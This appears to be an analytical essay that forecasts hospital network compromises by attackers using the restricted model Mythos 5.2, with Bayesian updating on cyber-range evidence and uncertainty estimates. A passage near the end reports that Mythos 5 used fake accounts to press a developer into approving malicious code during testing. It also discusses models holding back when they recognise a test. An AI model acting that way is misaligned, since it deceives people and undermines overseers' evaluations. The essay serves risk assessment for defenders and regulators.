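Mythos 5.2 is the newest restricted Mythos model, and no outside tester has published a measurement of its cyber ability, but people who run hospitals still have to plan for it. In a group of 1,000 hospitals, how many will lose control of their main network to an attacker using Mythos 5.2 between 8 December 2026 and 8 December 2027? Each hospital in the group has a few thousand staff, automated monitoring, a security team that works office hours, and some medical equipment that no longer gets security fixes.

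The count includes attackers who get past the safeguards on Fable 5.2, which uses the same underlying model, but not attacks that use a successor. Anthropic released three Mythos versions between June and November, so a successor will probably come out well before the year ends.

### The evidence on record

Very little of the public evidence concerns Mythos 5.2 itself, and much of the rest repeats a few original sources. For example, AISI, the NCSC, Constantin, Thesis9, KBY Technologies and *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) all reported the Zero Energy results, but only AISI ran the test. Similarly, *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1*, a long commentary, starts from Anthropic's system card, so the scores it discusses are not a second measurement.

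| Evidence | Status | Term it informs |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5.2 scored 76.3% on CyScenarioBench | First-hand, from the developer | $C$ |
| Mythos 5.2 roughly doubled Mythos 5.1's discovery metrics at Mozilla | First-hand, from a partner, without counts | $C$ |
| Two Astra models solved Zero Energy and Mythos 5 did not | First-hand, from AISI, but about other models | $C$ |
| Five further accounts of the Astra result | Repeat AISI | None |
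| Attackers used cheap open models and familiar weaknesses this autumn | First-hand, from the NCSC, reported by Martin | $a$ and $F$ |
| A forum group used Mythos Preview without permission in April | Second-hand, from the press | $N$ |
| An outside test of Mythos 5.2 | Missing | $C$ |
| Any Mythos model's results against defenders who respond | Missing | $F$ |
| The number of hostile users | Missing; Anthropic's logs may show some | $N$ and $a$ |

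### Updating on one capability question

The most useful missing result is how Mythos 5.2 would do on Zero Energy. Let $H$ be the claim that it would solve the range in more than half its runs, in AISI's set-up and with safeguards off. Bayes' rule is easiest to apply with odds, which are the chance that a claim is true divided by the chance that it is false:

$$\text{odds after} = \text{odds before} \times \frac{P(E\mid H)}{P(E\mid \text{not }H)}$$

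The fraction is the likelihood ratio for the evidence $E$, the same measure that applied to the months without a catastrophe.

A sceptical starting point was reasonable before 1 December. Constantin reported that AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, wrote, "We expected this range to hold for a lot longer". Suppose the starting odds were 1 to 2, a probability of 33%. All the percentages in the next table are illustrative judgements except Mythos 5.2's score.

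| Evidence | Chance if $H$ is true | Chance if $H$ is false | Likelihood ratio | Odds afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | | | | 0.5 |
| Two rival models solved the range in every completed run | 75% | 25% | 3 | 1.5 |
| Mythos 5.2 scored 76.3% on CyScenarioBench | 60% | 30% | 2 | 3.0 |
| Mythos 5 never completed the range | 80% | 100% | 0.8 | 2.4 |

Odds of 2.4 to 1 are a probability of 2.4 / 3.4, or 71%.

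The rivals' success is strong evidence because leading developers have tended to reach similar abilities within months of each other. The CyScenarioBench score would deserve a higher ratio if it were clearly comparable with GPT-6 Astra's 59%, which Irregular measured. Mythos 5's failure should barely change the estimate, because GPT-5.6 Sol also failed to solve the range and its successor then solved it every time.

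Someone else could reasonably choose other ratios. Ratios of 1.5 and 1.3 for the first two pieces of evidence give an estimate of 44%, while 5 and 3 give 86%. All three estimates leave real doubt, and a published test could remove most of it.

### Why six accounts of one test count once

The six accounts of the Astra result all describe the same result, so it would be a mistake to count them as six pieces of evidence and multiply by 3 for each. Doing so would give a combined ratio of 729 and a final probability of 99.8%.

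The mistake is to ignore what the reader already knows. For two pieces of evidence, the correct calculation is

$$\frac{P(E_1\mid H)}{P(E_1\mid \text{not }H)} \times \frac{P(E_2\mid E_1, H)}{P(E_2\mid E_1,\text{not }H)}$$

Once AISI has published its result, a news site is equally likely to cover it whether or not Mythos 5.2 could solve the range. The second fraction is therefore 1, and the article doesn't change the estimate. It may still contain useful details, such as the fact that the network had no security team.

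The NCSC's statement of 1 December is harder to weigh. It responded to AISI's test, but the NCSC's *Artificial intelligence and cyber intrusion* explains that its assessments also draw on classified intelligence and industry knowledge, so some of its confidence may come from evidence nobody else has seen. Outsiders can't tell how much, so a ratio only slightly above 1 is safer.

The same problem made the agreement about Mythos Preview in the spring look broader than it was, because three of the sources drew on AISI's tests. *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape*, from the policy think tank IAPS, relied on AISI's 3 successes in 10 for its account of complete attacks. Epoch AI included AISI's ranges and all four levels of its capture-the-flag tasks in the Cyber-ECI. Wiblin cited AISI's analysis as broadly consistent with Anthropic's claims. Each also used other evidence, but treating them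 as independent would count AISI's tests three times.

### Combining the terms of the threat

To extend the estimate from Zero Energy to a hospital, we assume Mythos 5.2 would complete the technical work of a hospital attack half the time if $H$ is true and a fifth of the time if it is false. The average weighted by the probability of $H$ is 0.71 × 0.5 + 0.29 × 0.2, or about 0.4. The other central values are also assumptions.

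| Term | Central value | Range | Factor of error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attempts on the group with Mythos 5.2, $N \times a$ | 6 (three attackers, two attempts each) | 1.2 to 30 | 5 |
| Chance that the model does the technical work, $C$ | 0.4 | 0.2 to 0.8 | 2 |
| Chance that the hospital then falls, $F$ | 0.1 | 0.03 to 0.3 | 3 |

The estimated number of attempts is low because access is still restricted and nobody has publicly tied an attack to Mythos. Attackers may also have no need for it. *There's now a Cyber Weapon Index* (Sanabria, 2026) reported no increase in attackers' use of zero-days as of September. But the estimate could be far too low if somebody has stolen the model or is secretly using a partner's account.

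A wide range for defences is justified. *CISA identifies security hurdles that led to very different results* (Geller, August 2026) describes two simulated attacks by the US cybersecurity agency that ended very differently because of the targets' security. Hospitals also find it disruptive to install fixes. IAPS cites a survey of 150 organisations with industrial equipment in which only 15% patched that equipment at least monthly.

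Multiplying the central values gives

$$T = 6 \times 0.4 \times 0.1 = 0.24$$

successful attacks across the 1,000 hospitals in the year. The next step is to combine the errors. A factor of 2 means that the true value could plausibly be half or double the central one. If the errors are independent and roughly bell-shaped on a logarithmic scale, their logarithms combine like the sides of a right-angled triangle:

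$$\ln f = \sqrt{(\ln 2)^2 + (\ln 5)^2 + (\ln 3)^2} = \sqrt{0.48 + 2.59 + 1.21} = 2.07$$

so $f = e^{2.07}$, or about 7.9. If each input range has a 90% chance of containing the true value, so does the combined range, which runs from 0.24 / 7.9 to 0.24 × 7.9, or 0.03 to 1.9 attacks.

Removing one term from the sum shows what perfect knowledge of it would achieve.

| What the estimator knows perfectly | Remaining factor of error |
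|---|---|
| Nothing | 7.9 |
| Capability | 7.0 |
| Defences | 5.8 |
| Access and attacker behaviour | 3.7 |

Even a perfect test of Mythos 5.2's capability would reduce the uncertainty factor only from 7.9 to 7.0, because capability contributes just 11% of the sum under the square root. Access and attacker behaviour together contribute 61%. Most public argument about Mythos has been about capability, which contributes the least to the uncertainty in this estimate.

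If attacks succeed independently, the chance of at least one success is $1-e^{-T}$, which is 21% when $T$ is 0.24. But $T$ is uncertain and could be much further above 0.24 than below it. Averaging the formula over the whole range of $T$ gives about 30%.

### Inputs that reverse the lesson

The result depends on the assumed factors, and there are realistic cases in which capability matters most.

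Suppose a bank hires a vetted firm to attack its own network with Mythos 5.2. The bank knows who has access and how many attempts they will make, and it knows its defences fairly well, so assume each of these two estimates is uncertain by a factor of 2. But if the attack needs a new zero-day, $C$ could be anywhere from 1% to 50%, a factor of about 7 either side of 7%. The combined uncertainty is then a factor of 8.8. Perfect knowledge of capability would cut it to 2.7, so a capability test would be well worth the bank's money.

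The errors may not be independent. A stronger model might attract more attackers, so an underestimate of $C$ would tend to come with an underestimate of $N \times a$. With a correlation of 0.5 between those two errors, the combined factor rises from 7.9 to 10.2. A perfect test of capability would then cut it to 5.9, because it would also reduce the uncertainty about the attackers. If all three terms were off by their full factor in the same direction, the estimate would be off by a factor of 2 × 5 × 3 = 30.

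Added capability is also harder to estimate than total capability. Kimi K3.1 Pro's successes on AISI's Doing Life range came against patched machines and signed network traffic, according to AIAIAI.FYI. Suppose K3.1 Pro would do the technical work of a hospital attack 25% of the time. Then the added capability of Mythos 5.2 is 0.4 − 0.25 = 0.15, and only 0.09 of the 0.24 attacks depend on Mythos 5.2. If $C$ is 0.2, the bottom of its range, Mythos 5.2 adds nothing. A multiplicative range can't include zero, so an estimator should calculate the threat with each model separately and subtract.

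### What outside analysis cannot remove

Four kinds of uncertainty would remain after the most careful reading of the public evidence.

- **Untried harnesses and budgets.** An attacker may build a better harness than any tester or spend far more. IAPS compares a model tested alone to a car engine, whose real performance depends on the fuel and suspension.
- **Secret results.** An American agency may have tested Mythos 5.2 already and be unable to publish.
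- **Unreleased checkpoints.** A thief inside Anthropic's systems might take something stronger than Mythos 5.2.
- **Different behaviour under test.** A model that recognises a test may act differently from one that an attacker is using.

A model that can tell when it is being tested could hold back, and its scores would then be too low. This is hard to measure, and the available evidence concerns how models behave rather than how skilled they are. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) describes how Mythos 5 used fake accounts to press a real developer to approve malicious code during AISI's July test. Newer models behaved better, but Anthropic and AISI disagreed about whether the reason was improved training or awareness of being evaluated. In the system card for Mythos 5.1, Anthropic raised its assessment of catastrophic alignment risk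 from "very low" to "low" because incidents in cyber evaluations had made the company less certain.

An estimator can assign a probability to such surprises. For example, if there is a 10% chance that one of them makes the true threat ten times as high, the probability of at least one successful attack rises from 30% to 35%, and the top of the 90% range rises from 1.9 to 3.7. The 10% is a guess, but leaving it out would mean assuming the chance is zero.

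### Writing the result down

Readers can assign different probabilities to words such as "could" and "may". British intelligence analysts instead use a fixed scale called the Probability Yardstick, which *Explaining uncertainty in UK intelligence assessment* describes.

| Term | Approximate probability |
|---|---|
| Remote chance | 0 to 5% |
| Highly unlikely | 10 to 20% |
| Unlikely | 25 to 35% |
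| Realistic possibility | 40% to just under 50% |
| Likely or probable | 55 to 75% |
| Highly likely | 80 to 90% |
| Almost certain | 95 to 100% |

The gaps between the yardstick's probability ranges discourage false precision, since few analysts can distinguish 36% from 39%. Analysts normally use the yardstick's terms instead of numbers so that judgements don't look too exact. When an estimate comes from a calculation, it is better to give both the term and the number so that readers can check the arithmetic. Analysts rate their confidence separately. The judgement here is "unlikely" with low confidence, but the same judgement could carry high confidence if it rested on years of data.

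With the illustrative inputs, the finished statement might be:

As of 8 December 2026, it is unlikely (about 35%) that an attacker using Claude Mythos 5.2, or Fable 5.2 with its safeguards defeated, will take control of the main network of any of these 1,000 hospitals within 12 months. The central estimate is about 0.3 successful attacks, with a 90% range of 0.03 to 3.7. Confidence is low because no outsider has published a test of this version and the number of hostile users is a guess.

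The central estimate is slightly above 0.24 because of the allowance for surprises. The statement should also list the findings that would change it:

- AISI publishes a Zero Energy result for Mythos 5.2. Before the allowance for surprises, success in most runs would raise the central estimate from 0.24 to 0.30, and failure would lower it to 0.12.
- Anthropic or a government confirms that a hostile group has a copy of the model. If attempts rose from 6 to 60, the estimate would rise to 2.4.
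- A tester shows how often the model beats a security team that responds, which would replace much of the guesswork in $F$.
- An open-weight model matches Mythos 5.2. The model's added threat would fall to about zero while the total threat to hospitals rose.

### What a defender, a regulator and a journalist need

The 35% is of little use to a hospital's security manager, who has to protect a single hospital from all attackers, because it covers a thousand hospitals and only one model. If attackers used K3.1 Pro in 500 attempts a year on the group, and $F$ was again 0.1, the expected number of successes would be 500 × 0.25 × 0.1 = 12.5 a year, about 50 times the number with Mythos 5.2. The manager can change $F$ but not $C$ or $N$. Halving $F$ would halve the expected number of successful attacks with either model, whichever estimate of Mythos is right.

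A regulator deciding whether to allow wider access needs to know how many more attacks would succeed as a result. If Anthropic released Mythos 5.2 without safeguards and all 500 attempts used it instead of K3.1 Pro, there would be 20 successful attacks instead of 12.5. With these inputs, the restriction prevents about seven or eight successful attacks a year on this group, for as long as no open model catches up. The regulator should also look at the top of the range, because a small chance of a very harmful outcome may justify a restriction that the central estimate doesn't.

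Journalists need the version, date and original source, and they need to keep the probability word. In November, ABC News' *UK cyber chief says UK will face AI cyberattacks on critical infrastructure* (2026) described AI cyberattacks on the UK's critical infrastructure by 2028 as "likely" in its first sentence, but its headline presented them as certain. On the yardstick, "likely" leaves a 25 to 45% chance that the attacks don't happen.

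Officials don't always express uncertainty in defined terms. NCSC's *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026) uses a defined term when it calls it "highly likely" that AI will increase attackers' speed and scale. But Martin reported that Richard Horne, the agency's chief executive, also warned of a "real prospect" of an unprecedented rise in incidents. That phrase isn't on the yardstick, so a reporter could usefully ask which yardstick term Horne would choose.

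### Checking earlier judgements against the record

By December there was enough evidence to check several judgements that people made between April and June.

| Judgement | Later evidence | How it held up |
|---|---|---|
| AISI, April: Mythos Preview can attack small, weakly defended networks; unclear for well-defended ones | A newer checkpoint finished the same range twice as often; Mythos 5 finished a better-defended one in 2 of 10 runs | Well |
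| Wiblin, April: Mythos can break into "almost any computer on Earth" | No test came close to showing this, and Wiblin withdrew it | Badly |
| Press, late April: GPT-5.5 is about level with Mythos Preview | Mythos Preview did much better on ExploitBench and, with a newer checkpoint, on AISI's ranges | Badly for exploit development |
| IAPS, spring: Chinese models could match Opus 4.6 by September and Mythos by November, or sooner | Kimi K3 slightly passed Opus 4.6 on one range in July; K3.1 Pro matched Mythos 5 on newer ranges | Well on networks; unknown for browser exploits |
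| Palo Alto Networks, May: AI-built exploits will be normal in attacks within three to five months | In November the NCSC had seen no new weaknesses in AI-assisted attacks | Probably too early |
| Epoch AI, June: Mythos Preview is a major advance in exploit development, but the gain in discovery is unclear | New exploit tests still showed a large lead over older models; the curl and AISLE results kept discovery in doubt | Well |
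| Five Eyes, June: AI will transform cyber operations in months, not years | No comparable rise in attacks by September, according to Martin; a marked rise in AI-assisted ones by November | Partly |

The press comparison failed partly because a newer checkpoint replaced the one AISI first tested, so a capability factor of 2 is reasonable only for one fixed version. An estimate covering every version of Mythos over a year would need a much wider range.

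Forecasts of what models could do were fairly accurate, though some were too cautious, including AISI's expectation for Zero Energy. Forecasts of what attackers would do tended to be too early. This is consistent with using a wider range for attacker behaviour than for capability, but seven judgements chosen with hindsight are weak evidence for the specific factors of 5 for behaviour and 2 for capability.

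A proper check would require the estimator to start recording each judgement now, with its date, version and yardstick term, and to decide in advance what would count as correct. If 20 independent judgements were all rated "likely", between 11 and 15 of them should come true. If 19 did, the estimator would have been too cautious, despite the high success rate.
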